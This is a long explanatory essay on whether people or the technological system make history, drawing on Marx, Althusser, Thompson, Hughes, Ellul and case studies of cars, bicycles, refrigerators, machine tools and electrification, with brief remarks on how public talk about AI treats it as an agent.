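# Who makes history, people or the technological system?

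## What does it mean to be the agent or the subject of history?

Historians and philosophers have long disagreed about what drives historical change. Many credit people, such as rulers, inventors, social classes or voters. Others credit something larger than any person, such as climate, the economy or, especially since the industrial revolution, technology. The dispute over technology has two main sides. On the human-centred account, people, singly or in groups, are the primary agents of history, and machines are the means they use. On the system-centred account, a larger system that includes people as parts sets the direction of history, and most human decisions are adjustments to it.

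Zimmerman (2026), a technology investor, states the human-centred view plainly: "What determines the character and nature of our technology is us." The same essay describes the opposite view, the American historian Lewis Mumford's idea of the Megamachine, a social order that uses human beings as interchangeable parts. "Making history" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement comes from people using the phrase in different senses.

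### Causes, agents and subjects

A cause is anything that makes a difference to what happens, while an agent has goals and acts on them. A drought can bring down a kingdom, but it has no goals, so it is a cause and not an agent. A general is an agent, and on most views so is a government.

The subject of history is the thing whose development history describes and whose aims or needs explain history's direction. For Hegel the subject is spirit, for nationalist historians it is the nation, and for Marxists it is usually classes. Someone can be an agent without being the subject. A clerk in an imperial tax office pursues his own goals, but he enters the empire's history, if at all, as one of the empire's parts. Something may also be the subject without being an agent, because the definition includes needs as well as aims. A city needs water whether or not it can want anything, and a historian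 could explain a century of aqueducts by that need.

The rebuilding of American cities around the car in the twentieth century shows how much room this leaves. One way to tell it is through drivers and planners. Families bought cars because a car took them where they liked when they liked, and with a car they could live in a house with a garden miles from work. Planners drew the roads that made this possible. Some of them had other ends in view as well: Robert Moses, who planned much of modern New York, allegedly had bridges built too low for buses, so that people without cars, many of them Black, could not reach the beach. (The story is famous and contested.)

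A historian could also tell the story through firms and states. Carmakers and oil companies wanted sales, and developers wanted cheap land to become valuable. Congress funded the interstate highways in 1956, and local councils required parking spaces in new buildings. In this version, individual drivers mostly respond to what larger organisations offer.

An account can also treat the road system itself as the main actor. A new road brings cheap land within reach of the centre. Houses go up there, followed by shops. The trams lose passengers and cut their services, so people who had managed without a car now need one. Traffic fills the road, engineers widen it, and land still further out comes within reach. People take every one of these steps, but the explanation doesn't depend on who they are, because it explains the sequence by what the network makes easier and what it requires to keep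 working.

The three versions agree on the facts and differ mainly in the scale at which they describe events. Allan Dafoe, who wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism and now works at Google DeepMind, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that the scale researchers choose largely predicts their answer. Those who study particular decisions closely tend to conclude that ideas and individuals matter, while those who study long stretches of time tend to reach more deterministic conclusions. Dafoe thinks both have found something real, and compares them to people studying the sea. Some can explain many waves by watching wind and thrown stones. Another who notices that the water is highest under the Moon has also discovered something, even before anyone can explain the mechanism, though it is fair to challenge the claim for lacking one.

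The historian Thomas Misa recommends studying institutions that sit between the individual and the state, or between the firm and the market, according to The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?*, a blog review of a 1994 essay collection with that title. For the car, these might be zoning boards and associations of highway engineers. This is sensible advice for a historian, but it does not settle whether people or the technological system comes first, because such an institution can be a tool of its members or, like a driver, part of a larger system.

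### What "primary" can mean

Chandler (1995), an essay on theories of media and technology, describes technological determinism as a doctrine of "historical or causal primacy". Paragas and Lin (2016), in *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, relay a common distinction between hard and soft forms of the claim. In the hard form, technology is a necessary or sufficient condition of social change. In the soft form, it is a key factor that may facilitate social change.

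This grading does not help much with the car. The car was necessary for the car-dependent city, but so were cheap fuel and households with money to spend. It was not sufficient, since Amsterdam and Tokyo also got cars but kept dense centres where many people travel by bicycle or train. The remaining grade, "key factor", fits the car, but hardly anyone on either side would deny that.

Three specific questions make better tests. Would the outcome have been much the same with different people, or with different technology (the replacement test)? Whose goals explain the direction events took (the purpose test)? Who can notice that the course is bad and change it (the correction test)?

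The replacement test can be applied to the car by changing first the people, then the technology. Without any one planner or carmaker, the suburbs would probably have spread anyway, because many others were ready to sell cheap cars and build roads. Replacing a whole country's laws and habits with another's does change the result, as Amsterdam suggests. Electric cars were on sale early in the twentieth century, and if they had beaten petrol cars, the air would have been cleaner but the map might look much the same, since an electric car needs as much road and parking. Without private cars of any kind, a suburb of detached houses far from the nearest shop would be impractical. Within the United States, East Coast cities that took shape before the car still differ visibly from West Coast cities that grew up with it, though the comparison is rough because the cities also differ in age and land.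 So individual people look replaceable here and the car as a type does not, with national policy somewhere in between. Much depends on how large a replacement is being considered, which people who argue about "different technology" seldom specify.

The purpose test gives a different result. At every step, human goals are easy to find. Drivers wanted shorter journeys, carmakers wanted sales, and governments wanted growth and votes. But hardly anyone aimed for a city where buying milk takes a car journey and the roads are full by eight in the morning. The goals explain the individual steps better than they explain the overall result. This does not show that the road network itself had a purpose, since the result may not have been intended at all.

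By the correction test, people count as agents again, but fewer of them do. Residents can see that a road has ruined their street, and traffic engineers can measure the delays, while the road itself can do neither. But a single driver who sees the problem can't correct it, because giving up the car changes that driver's life and leaves the city as it was. A city council or a legislature can do more, though its power shrinks as the city is built around cars. Dafoe illustrates this with American car dependence, where a dense centre for pedestrians becomes hard to create once a city has spread out. San Francisco did demolish its Embarcadero Freeway in 1991, after an earthquake had damaged it.

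Someone can therefore use the replacement test to argue that the car made the modern American city, or the correction test to argue that people made it. The two sides may agree about every event. The purpose test does not fully support either argument.

The historian Thomas Hughes called the way correction gets harder "technological momentum". The Frailest Thing summarises the idea as a compromise between two schools, in which social constructivists, who explain technologies by the choices and conflicts of the groups around them, best describe young systems, and determinists best describe mature ones. If Hughes is right, the correction test's answer for the car depends on the date. In 1910 a great many people could have altered its course easily, but by 1970 far fewer could, and with much more difficulty. Dafoe cautions that people probably overrate how much early choices matter, because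 some technological paths had so much better a balance of benefits and drawbacks that most societies would have ended up on them anyway.

### System autonomy and machine autonomy

The car city is one part of the technological system, which is the world's linked machines, infrastructure and methods, together with the organisations that run them. It includes roads, refineries, the electricity grid and accounting rules, as well as the firms and ministries that maintain them.

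Swer (2014), in *Determining technology*, distinguishes technology as artefact, such as a hammer, from technology as system, a large structure that includes both devices and people. It is clear who is directing a hammer, but Swer argues that it is far less clear who is guiding a system, where the link between what a user wants and what happens is indirect. Swer also notes that those who see technology as a neutral instrument tend to analyse artefacts, while determinists tend to analyse systems, which explains much of why they reach different conclusions. Because people are part of the system, asking "people or the system?" is slightly misleading. The issue is whether people direct the system they belong to or are directed by it.

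Writers on both sides use the word "autonomous" for two unrelated properties. System autonomy is the technological system's tendency to follow a course that nobody in it chose or can readily change. Machine autonomy is a single machine's ability to pursue a task without step-by-step human direction.

A technological system can develop in a direction that no one chose and few can alter, even if none of its parts acts on its own. The road network grew this way, although asphalt carries out no tasks and, until recently, a person steered every vehicle. A robotic lawnmower does act on its own, finding its way around the flower beds, but its owner can put it in the shed and life goes on as before. The two properties can occur together, as they would in a city that had come to rely on fleets of self-driving cars, but evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

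Public talk about artificial intelligence often does not distinguish the agent of history from its subject. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) gives the example of an October 2025 video lecture in which Senator Bernie Sanders presented AI as something that people had unleashed and that now acts on society with nobody in charge. The essay argues that almost every influential American who discusses AI speaks this way, while academic specialists mostly explain technology by the social forces that shape it. "Nobody is in charge" might mean that no one steers the industry or that the programs act by themselves. The first problem calls for law or agreement among competitors, and the second for engineering and supervision.

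### Technological determinism and Bimber's three versions

Technological determinism is the claim that technology develops along a set course and shapes society more than society shapes it. The American economist Thorstein Veblen apparently coined the term. The claim has two parts, and a person can accept one without the other. Someone might believe that inventions arrive in a fixed order but that societies do very different things with them, or that whatever machines a society builds will remake it, though it could have built different ones.

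Few scholars call themselves determinists. Dafoe recalls hearing as a doctoral student at Cornell that determinism was a straw man that no serious person defended. Part of the difficulty is that the word covers several doctrines. The political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three of them in an essay for the 1994 collection.

In the normative version, a society adopts efficiency as its norm and lets it override ethical and political judgement. Highway engineers follow such a norm when they choose a route by minutes saved per dollar and count the neighbourhood in its path only as an expense.

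In the nomological version (from the Greek *nomos*, law), technology develops according to its own laws, and social change follows from it. Swer quotes Bimber's formula that, given the laws of nature and the past and present state of technology, "there is only one future course of social change". The Frailest Thing names *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), by the economist Robert Heilbroner, as representative of this approach. Heilbroner posed the question in the form that later historians took up. The idea goes back to Karl Marx's remark in 1847 that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. Marx's readers disagree about whether he was a determinist.

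In the last version, technology has effects that nobody planned or foresaw, so societies end up where no one meant to go. According to Dafoe, the political theorist Langdon Winner has written of a "sea of unintended consequences". Winner's *Autonomous Technology* treats this "drift" separately from determinism, which seems right, because a society can lack control over its direction without following a fixed course.

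Only the nomological version denies that people can direct history. A society that has made efficiency its norm can still debate that norm and give it up. Unintended consequences show that people foresee badly, but not that they are unable to change course once they see where they are heading. Bimber similarly counted only the nomological account as both technological and determinist in the strict sense. After applying this standard to the debate about Marx, he judged that a theory of history that met it would be implausible, and he urged scholars to drop the language of determinism altogether.

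Swer objects that this argument succeeds too easily. Bimber's definition may be the clearest available, but hardly anyone has ever held the view it describes, and it excludes most of the thinkers whom others call determinists. Those thinkers generally use "determine" in the historian's looser sense, in which technology shapes, limits or decides what happens without fixing everything in advance. Strict determinism also gives technology no special role. If the laws of nature fix the whole future, they fix what machines do as much as what people do, and neither is in charge of history.

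The milder versions may also constrain people more than Bimber's classification suggests. The norm of efficiency is an example. Dafoe quotes an old saying that technology merely opens a door, and replies that military and economic competition forces people through it. A town that keeps its narrow high street out of affection may lose its shoppers to the next town, which has built a car park. Its citizens remain free to give up the norm, but they will bear the losses that follow. A defender of the human-centred account will stress that this pressure comes from other people, but none of those people need have intended it, and none can remove it alone. System autonomy of this kind requires no law of history, and it is a much more serious rival to the human-centred account than the doctrine Bimber refuted.

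### Dependence, control and the shutdown option

Three further things determine how serious a rival a machine or system is to people as the agent of history. Dependence is how much people would lose if it stopped, given the substitutes they have. Control is the ability to set goals, reach them reliably, and change them. A shutdown option is the practical ability to stop the machine or system, whether or not anyone uses it.

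The quickest reply to any system-centred account of history is that people could always switch the system off, but being able to do so gives them only limited control. In a city built around cars, a mayor with enough police and barriers might close every road tonight. Within days the shops would run short of food and nurses would be unable to get to the hospitals, so almost nobody would choose to do it. Closing the roads also would not bring back the trams or move the houses nearer to the shops, which control over the shape of the city would require. The option can still matter when nobody uses it, because a haulage firm that knows the council can close a road to lorries has a reason to bargain over night deliveries. The system also depends on people, since a road that no crew repairs will break up within years.

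## What is the case that people make history?

Defenders of the human-centred account disagree about which people make history. The Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle gave the simplest answer in *On Heroes, Hero-Worship, and the Heroic in History* (1841), where he called the history of the world "but the biography of great men". His examples included Muhammad, Luther and Napoleon. Herbert Spencer, an English social theorist, replied in 1873 that a society must produce a great man before he can remake it.

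Leaders sometimes die suddenly, which allows a fairly clean version of the replacement test. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, 2005) compares countries' economic growth before and after a national leader died in office of illness or accident, using 57 such deaths since the Second World War. Growth changed by more than chance would explain, but mainly in autocracies, with no clear effect in democracies. Carlyle seems to be right about some leaders, but how much one person matters depends on how far others can restrain them.

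Other accounts therefore start from institutions, meaning the laws, offices and customs within which people act. *Why Nations Fail* (2012), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, uses Korea as an example. Korea was one country until 1945, with one language and a shared culture, and the North had more of the heavy industry. Two governments then set up very different rules about property and power, and the South is now many times richer. This account is still human-centred because people wrote the rules, although the Soviet Union and the United States had a large say in who wrote them, and most Koreans had no say.

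### Marx, Althusser and Thompson

Karl Marx put classes where Carlyle had put heroes. In December 1851 Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, the president of France and a nephew of the first Napoleon, overthrew the republic. Marx, in *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte*, explained how this had been possible, and Marx published the essay the next year in a German magazine in New York. Near the beginning comes the most famous sentence in the debate: "Men make their own history, but they do not make it as they please". The rest of the sentence adds that the past hands them the circumstances in which they act. (In the original Marx wrote *die Menschen*, which means people and not only men.)

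The coup illustrates Marx's point. France had millions of peasants with small plots, who worked apart from one another and had no organisation of their own. Many had voted for Louis-Napoleon because they revered his uncle, Napoleon. Marx later wrote that the class struggle in France had allowed "a grotesque mediocrity" to play a hero's part, which is almost the opposite of Carlyle's view. Marx counted ideas among the inherited circumstances, along with land and money. He thought that the tradition of dead generations "weighs like a nightmare on the brains of the living", and that even revolutionaries imitate earlier revolutions.

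Almost anyone can accept Marx's sentence, so it is of limited use in settling the dispute, which is about how much weight to give each half. Marx and his collaborator Friedrich Engels never made up their minds. Matthews (2002), in *The Poverty of Strategy*, finds them moving back and forth between two explanations of how socialism would arrive. In one, the working class would bring it about by its own will. In the other, it would follow from the growth of the productive forces, roughly a society's tools, machines and skills. If the productive forces were enough, Britain should have become socialist first, because it was the most industrial country in the world. Yet by 1870 Marx was complaining that British workers had every material condition for a revolution but lacked the "revolutionary passion".

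A century later the French philosopher Louis Althusser took the half about circumstances to an extreme. John Lewis, a British communist, had defended the view that "man" makes history. According to Generation Online's *Bookmarks on Althusser's 'Reply to John Lewis'*, Althusser replied that the masses make history and that class struggle is its motor. In his view, classes exist only in struggle, and the struggle has no author, so history is a "process without a subject". A remark printed after the reply in *Essays in Self-Criticism* (Althusser, 1976) extends the phrase to a process without a subject or goals.

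The slogan uses "subject" in a narrow sense. According to an essay on structuralism at Ethical Politics, Althusser borrowed the word from legal theory and used it to mean an individual who is responsible for his or her own actions. A class is not a subject in that sense, even though its interests and power affect history. Class struggle might still be the subject of history if "subject" means what history is about.

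Althusser's picture of the individual is more of a challenge. Suppose a mill owner in 1830 wants to pay double wages. Competitors undercut him, he goes bankrupt, and somebody less generous buys the mill. His position as mill owner explains more of what happens than his character does. Althusser extended this kind of explanation to society as a whole, treating individuals as *Träger*, or carriers, of a structure that assigns them their roles.

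The English historian E. P. Thompson had spent years arguing the opposite. *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) describes weavers, croppers and artisans who helped make their own class, which was not simply a product of the factories. Thompson had also left the Communist Party in 1956, the year Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising, and associated talk of historical necessity with excuses for such repression. In *The Poverty of Theory* (1978), Thompson attacked Althusser at length and with great scorn. Roy Porter's 1980 review of the quarrel, *English Marxists in dispute*, reports that Thompson found Althusser's school arrogant and authoritarian, and neither materialist nor Marxist.

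Thompson's scornful attack on Althusser contains an argument about experience. People's conditions change when bread becomes expensive or a trade collapses. Because people are rational, they think about what is happening to them, and their conclusions put pressure on existing beliefs and laws. "People starve: their survivors think in new ways about the market," Thompson wrote. Those new thoughts then alter the conditions. Althusser's theory had no place for this thinking, and Thompson concluded that Althusser could not explain change, or even class struggle.

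Thompson's earlier research on food riots supports this. In eighteenth-century England, hungry crowds often sold the grain they seized at what they considered a fair price instead of looting it, and sometimes gave the money to the owner. A shared belief about just prices explains this in a way that hunger alone does not. But a free market in grain spread anyway, so the riots are better evidence that people interpret their circumstances than that they direct history. Thompson's own politics met a similar limit. In 1960 he argued that a transition to socialism would depend on "the consciousness and will of the people", but Matthews judges that within a few years objective conditions, including the Labour Party's hold on British workers, stood in the way of this hope.

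### Anderson's three kinds of goal

Perry Anderson, a British historian and long-time editor of the *New Left Review*, answered Thompson in *Arguments within English Marxism* (1980). According to *Notes on the Anderson-Thompson debates*, by the blogger aonchiallach, Anderson granted that Althusser's theory of knowledge was circular but complained that Thompson used "agency" in two senses. An agent can be someone who initiates action or someone who acts for another, as an estate agent acts for a seller. Anderson thought it better to ask what people were trying to do.

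In *Politics as Daily Life*, the oral historian Ronald Fraser describes Anderson's division of goals into three kinds. Most people spend most of their lives on private goals, such as farming a plot, choosing whom to marry or keeping up a home, which usually leave society unchanged. Some also pursue public goals, through wars, religious movements, trading voyages or political campaigns, but generally within an order they accept. People rarely pursue the third kind, in which they set out together to decide what shape the whole society should have. Fraser reports that the earliest examples are the American and French Revolutions.

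Porpora (1985), in *The Role of Agency in History*, places Anderson between Althusser, who dismissed agency as an illusion, and Thompson, who gave it primacy, because Anderson thought agency had become more important with the modern revolutionary socialist movement. On this view, the human-centred account is truer of some periods than of others. This is a large concession because it implies that for most of history nobody was trying to direct its course, and the revolutionaries who did try often produced results they had not intended.

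Fraser adds the qualification that private goals can also change social relations, as they did among American slaves and Andalusian day-labourers. Someone who only wants a bearable working day may end up changing what employers can demand. In the women's movement, private goals merged into a collective one.

Technology is a hard case for Anderson's third kind. People buy machines for private reasons, and firms and armies develop them to beat their rivals. Hardly any society has collectively decided what its machines should be for. If people still make technological history, we should be able to find them choosing between workable designs. Historians and sociologists have looked for such choices in detail.

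### Bicycles, machine tools and refrigerators

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the bicycle to argue against the idea that inventions progress in a straight line from worse to better. In the 1870s the leading design was the high-wheeler, or penny-farthing. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a bigger wheel carried the rider further with each turn. The rider sat above that wheel, and a stone in the road could pitch him over the handlebars. Athletic young men enjoyed the risk, or at least being seen to take it, but women in long skirts and older men found the machine dangerous. Makers tried tricycles, high-wheelers with the small wheel in front, and low "safety" bicycles with a chain to the rear wheel.

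In 1888 John Boyd Dunlop introduced a practical air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration. Racing cyclists did not much mind vibration and laughed at the tyre until riders using it began to win. They then saw it as a way to go faster and wanted the same bicycle as everyone else. Pinch and Bijker date the whole process of settling on a design from 1879 to 1898. The choice came from many riders, each with a private reason, and from makers competing to sell to them, rather than from any single person or firm.

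Pinch and Bijker show well that different groups wanted different bicycles, but they don't show that the high-wheeler could have won. The length of a rider's legs limited the size of the wheel, and so how far the bicycle went with each turn of the pedals. A chain and gears let a bicycle with small wheels go just as far. Once chains were good enough, the low bicycle was safer and, with air tyres, faster too. Nick Clayton, a historian of cycling, also complained in 2002 that they had used unreliable secondary histories.

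A later episode is a better example of people closing off an alternative. In 1933 Francis Faure broke the record for distance cycled in an hour. He rode a recumbent, a bicycle whose rider leans back with the pedals in front. The next year the sport's governing body adopted rules that excluded recumbents from ordinary racing. But recumbents are awkward on hills and hard to see in traffic, so they might not have become the most common bicycle on the streets whatever the racing rules were.

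Fewer people decided how to automate machine tools, and they had more power. A machine tool cuts metal into parts, and until the 1940s a skilled machinist usually guided it. In *Forces of Production*, the historian David Noble (1984) describes two ways of automating this work. In record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape, and the machine then followed the tape to cut more copies. In numerical control, a programmer in an office converted the drawing of the part into numbers for the machine to follow. General Electric built a working record-playback system soon after the Second World War. Numerical control came largely out of a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the US Air Force paid for.

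By Noble's figures, the military spent at least $62 million between 1949 and 1959 on developing numerical control and moving it into industry. The Air Force, which wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves, bought more than 100 of the machines for its contractors. Noble argues that managers had a further motive. Record-playback left the skill, and with it control over the pace of work, with the machinist, while numerical control could move both into an office. Machinists had no say in the decision, although they had the most to lose from it.

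Noble's evidence about motives is good, because managers and engineers wrote openly about reducing their reliance on skilled workers. The evidence that record-playback could have won is mixed. It worked, and manufacturers later taught painting robots in much the same way. For ordinary parts in a small workshop, it might well have been the better buy. But no machinist could steer a cutter by hand through some of the shapes the Air Force wanted, so record-playback couldn't produce them. Both methods could plausibly have been used, with numerical control in aircraft plants and record-playback in many other shops.

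The choice of machine also determined less than Noble's account might suggest. Around 1980 the sociologist Arndt Sorge and colleagues compared British and West German factories that used computer-controlled tools, and found that German firms more often let machinists write and correct the programs. Managers could therefore use the winning technology and still return skilled work to the shop floor, if they wanted to.

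Ruth Schwartz Cowan (1985), in *How the Refrigerator Got Its Hum*, asks why American kitchens have electric refrigerators rather than gas ones. In an electric refrigerator, a motor compresses a gas, which gives off heat as it turns to liquid and absorbs heat from the food compartment as it evaporates. A gas refrigerator uses a small flame instead of a motor. The flame drives ammonia out of water, and the ammonia condenses, evaporates inside the cabinet and dissolves in the water again. The gas refrigerator had almost no moving parts, so it was silent and had little that could wear out.

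The American firm Servel began selling gas refrigerators, to a Swedish design, in the 1920s. General Electric, General Motors and Westinghouse backed electric models. General Electric also made equipment for power stations, whose owners would profit from an appliance that drew current day and night. It put its money and engineers into the compressor, and promoted its 1927 "Monitor Top" model lavishly. According to The Henry Ford's *General Electric "Monitor-Top" Refrigerator, circa 1934*, 10% of American households had an electric refrigerator in 1930 and 56% had one in 1940. The manufacturers had therefore decided where to invest before most families bought a refrigerator.

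Improbable Research's *To fail by looking at all ‘failed’ technology as failure* (2012) reproduces a passage in which Cowan argues more broadly that other "failed" household machines also worked perfectly well. Technical experts preferred the central vacuum cleaner, for example, but it lost to noisier portable ones, partly because firms such as Hoover sent salesmen from door to door.

Of the three losing designs, the gas refrigerator probably had the best chance. Servel sold it for about thirty years, and some refrigerators in caravans and hotel rooms still work on the same principle. The main evidence against it is that compression uses energy about twice as efficiently as absorption, the method gas refrigerators use, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Refrigerators and Freezers*. This difference mattered less in the 1920s than it suggests, because power stations lost most of the energy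 in their fuel before any current reached a kitchen, and running costs depended on the local prices of gas and electricity. Early gas models also needed a supply of cooling water, and badly maintained ones could give off carbon monoxide. With richer backers, gas might have kept a large share of the market, though it seems less likely to have driven out the compressor.

The sociologist Judy Wajcman objected that Cowan's account described rival manufacturers and housewives who cared only about price. But Cowan elsewhere recommended studying the "consumption junction", the place and time at which a customer chooses between technologies. In *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems*, Shields (2007) treats this as one of four influential models in the field, alongside Bijker's. The model suits the bicycle better than the refrigerator, because cyclists changed what makers offered,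 while most refrigerator buyers chose one of the designs that large firms had already decided to promote.

### The people missing from the sentence

To say that "automation deskilled the machinist" in American factories leaves out the Air Force, the managers and the engineers. The American historian Leo Marx objected to this way of speaking on political grounds in a 1997 essay, where he called technology a "hazardous concept". He argued that when people speak of technology as a thing that acts, they stop asking who is using it and for what, so the people responsible don't have to answer.

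People often say that AI takes jobs, even when managers decide on the cuts. In October 2025 Amazon announced that it would cut about 14,000 office jobs, and in the same message called the current generation of AI the most transformative technology since the internet. Many reports presented the cuts as AI replacing workers. Two days later the chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", and attributed them to company culture. Whatever the real reason, managers chose how many people would go and from which departments. Employees who know that a manager, rather than AI, took away their jobs have someone to argue with, and can ask for reasons, join a union or go to court.

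This is a strong objection to a way of speaking, but a weaker one to the system-centred account itself. It shows that somebody made a decision, as Althusser's mill owner did when he signed the wage slips, but not that the person had much room to decide otherwise.

### Hughes's technological momentum

Thomas Hughes argued that people shape technological systems while the systems are young, but are shaped by them once they are old. If he is right, the bicycle, the machine tool and the refrigerator are favourable cases for the human-centred account, because all three were young when people chose between designs. Hughes's main case is electrification, which *Networks of Power* (1983) follows in the United States, Britain and Germany from 1880 to 1930.

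When Thomas Edison opened a power station on Pearl Street in Manhattan in 1882, he could still decide almost everything about the system. He had to match the price of gaslight, and copper wire was a large part of his costs. A lamp that needed less current would allow thinner wires, so he looked for a filament with high resistance and ran the lamps at about 110 volts, close to the 120 or so that American sockets still supply.

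Edison's direct current could not travel much more than a mile at a reasonable cost. Hughes calls a component that holds back the rest of a system a "reverse salient", after the part of an army's front line that has fallen behind. Engineers concentrate on such components, and in this case they got around the limit with alternating current, which transformers can raise to a high voltage to send over long distances and lower again for use. The basic design was still open at this stage, and inventors and investors fought over it.

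Politics also shaped the young systems. In Chicago the utility manager Samuel Insull bought up competitors and built one large network. In London local authorities guarded their powers with Parliament's protection, so before the First World War Greater London had 65 electrical utilities and ten frequencies, by Hughes's count. Both cities could buy much the same equipment. The difference between them is some of the best evidence that people make technological history, because it comes from two large systems in actual use rather than a guess about what might have happened.

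As the networks grew, their requirements began to shape the decisions of the people who ran them. A generator costs nearly as much to own when it is idle as when it is running, and electricity was hard to store. Lighting kept the generators busy only in the evening, so Insull offered cheap rates to streetcar companies and factories, which used power during the day. Utilities later sold electric irons and refrigerators to households. Refrigerators were ideal because they ran all night. In Cowan's history, General Electric freely chose to back the compressor refrigerator, but the forty-year-old electrical system also made that choice profitable.

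By then many people had a stake in the existing arrangement. Investors had lent money against power stations that would take decades to pay for themselves. Universities trained engineers in the established methods, and regulators wrote their rules around the established companies. Hughes compared this to the momentum of a moving body, which has mass, speed and direction. He did not think this momentum made the system independent of people. He wrote in 1987 that large technological systems "do not become autonomous; they acquire momentum".

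Britain changed course in 1926, when Parliament created a Central Electricity Board, which built a national grid and imposed a standard frequency of 50 cycles per second. North-east England had been running at 40, so factories there had to replace or rebuild their motors. Parliament could still make this change some forty years after the first power stations, though at considerable cost. A factory owner in Newcastle could not have made it, and a customer in London could do little about the ten frequencies in use there.

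Hughes's reply therefore preserves the human-centred account, but whether it holds depends on the date and on who is acting. Its defenders can answer that people create a system's momentum, much as earlier generations created Marx's inherited circumstances. That is true, but the people who made the choices are usually dead by the time the choices become hard to reverse, and the correction test is about who can change course now. In the 1890s an electricity company in Tokyo bought German generators that ran at 50 cycles per second, and one in Osaka bought American generators that ran at 60. Japan's grid has been split into two incompatible halves ever since. When the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 shut down power stations in the east, the converters between the halves could carry only about one gigawatt, and the Tokyo region had rolling blackouts while power stations in the west had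 electricity to spare.

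## What is the case that technology has become the subject of history?

Thomas Hughes thought that large technological systems gather momentum without becoming autonomous. But the French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued that technology had become autonomous by the middle of the twentieth century, and the philosopher Günther Anders argued that it had replaced people as the subject of history. Martin Heidegger denied that modern technology was merely a human tool. Langdon Winner agreed that people had lost control of much of it, but blamed much of this on their own inattention.

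To say that technology is out of control can mean that nobody is trying to direct it, that there is no way to direct it, or that it can be directed only if enough people act together. These situations look much the same to an observer, but people are helpless only if there is no way to direct it.

### Ellul's argument from efficiency

In *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1954) uses the word "technique" for "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of activity, at a given stage of development. Technique includes a lathe, a police card index, a propaganda campaign and a course of vocational training. In each case someone has compared ways of reaching a result and chosen the one that works best. Machines are only a small part of technique, though Ellul thinks they show it in its purest form.

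Suppose surgeons know two ways to do an operation, and one saves more patients. Any competent surgeon will adopt that one. Ellul likens this to the fact that four is greater than three, which nobody decides. He says a person who picks the more efficient method is only registering a result, and a machine could do the same. He calls this the automatism of technical choice. People can still prefer an older or kinder method, but they will lose to competitors who use the efficient one.

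Technology grows as thousands of technicians make small improvements, until a larger invention comes within reach of anyone who is up to date. According to Ellul, researchers in Germany, Norway, France, the Soviet Union and the United States had all reached nearly the same point in atomic research by 1939. Technology also grows because its solutions create new problems that require further techniques. Waste-disposal units in kitchen sinks made housework easier but polluted the rivers, so engineers had to find ways of putting oxygen back into the water.

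Ellul calls this self-augmentation. His two laws are that technical progress is irreversible within a given civilisation, and that it tends to grow geometrically because techniques combine. Ten techniques make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the number of techniques roughly quadruples the pairs. If even a small fixed share of those pairs led to something new, growth would soon be faster than any geometric progression. Growth has not been that fast, so most combinations must be useless or too expensive to try, and somebody has to decide which ones to pursue.

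Techniques also come to depend on one another. After 1733, weavers with the flying shuttle used yarn faster than spinners could supply it. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny then produced more yarn than the weavers could use, and Edmund Cartwright's power loom let weaving catch up. According to Ellul, the larger output required new forms of credit, then railways and timetables, then planned cities, and finally mass entertainment to make life in those cities bearable.

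For this reason Ellul denies that a society can keep the good techniques and discard the bad. His example is police files. Everyone wants the police to catch criminals, but to be sure of catching them, the police need to know about everybody. In 1951 the head of the Paris police described a register of people the police had ever suspected of anything, even if there was no legal document against them. Ellul guessed that such a register would cover half the men in the country.

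The argument starts from the claim that people adopt the most efficient method available. Each adoption makes further methods possible or necessary. The methods form a whole, so removing one part changes the rest. The whole therefore develops by its own logic, whatever people wish, which is what Ellul means when he calls technique autonomous. In his view, only the laws of physics and biology constrain it.

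The premise about choice is the weakest. Four is greater than three because both are numbers on one scale, but methods usually differ in several ways at once. The gas refrigerator was quieter and the electric one used less energy, and no calculation shows which of these matters more. Ellul partly answers this by saying that the best method varies with climate, country and population. He also says that firms that broke up their giant factories after building them, or gave up fast production for steadier production, were still improving the method. But if a decision to produce less also counts as obedience to efficiency, it is hard to think of a decision that would count against the theory.

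Ellul himself reports that some owners kept efficient machines out of use. Some firms bought the patents on new machines so that nobody would use them, and others bought working machinery and destroyed it. He took such cases to show that capitalism was obstructing technique and that technique would crush capitalism. Seventy years later, firms still buy patents to block their rivals, and capitalism has outlasted the Soviet Union, which claimed to let technical progress go unhindered.

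Ellul's account of nuclear power has a similar problem. He argued that atomic research had to pass through the bomb, because a bomb was easier to make than a power station and industrial use required solving all the bomb's problems first. But physicists in Chicago ran the first reactor in December 1942, more than two years before anyone exploded a bomb, and Canada, Japan and Sweden have nuclear power stations and have never built a bomb. To a large extent these countries learned from others that had built one, which a defender of Ellul could point out, but they still adopted nuclear power without adopting the bomb.

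### Ellul on stopping or redirecting technique

Ellul thinks people confuse technique with machines when they reply, as most do, that technology is neutral and everything depends on how people use it. A driver can run over a neighbour, but that is a crime and has nothing to do with what cars are for. A technique is already a way of using things, the one that gets the most out of them, so asking people to use things differently on moral grounds means asking them to give up the technique.

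Another common reply is that the state can take charge of technology. In his later book *The Technological System* (1977), Ellul mocks the many writers who end their critiques of technology by handing the problem to a wise and disinterested government that nobody has ever seen. Real ministers rely on technicians to tell them what is possible, and they want power, which technique supplies. Ellul reports that in 1968 Peru asked Soviet experts how to mine the difficult copper deposits at Cuajone. After studying the site, the experts advised giving the work to the Americans, because only the United States had the right technology.

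Ellul also denied that the technological system can correct itself, because it lacks the feedback that would detect a bad result and change whatever produced it. Without that feedback, he said, builders in France put up the same kind of cheap housing for twenty years although its effects on the residents were known to be disastrous, and governments pressed on with the supersonic airliner Concorde. He thought only people could carry information about such harm back to the point where the decisions begin, but those people have jobs and habits within the system themselves, and he doubted that they would do it.

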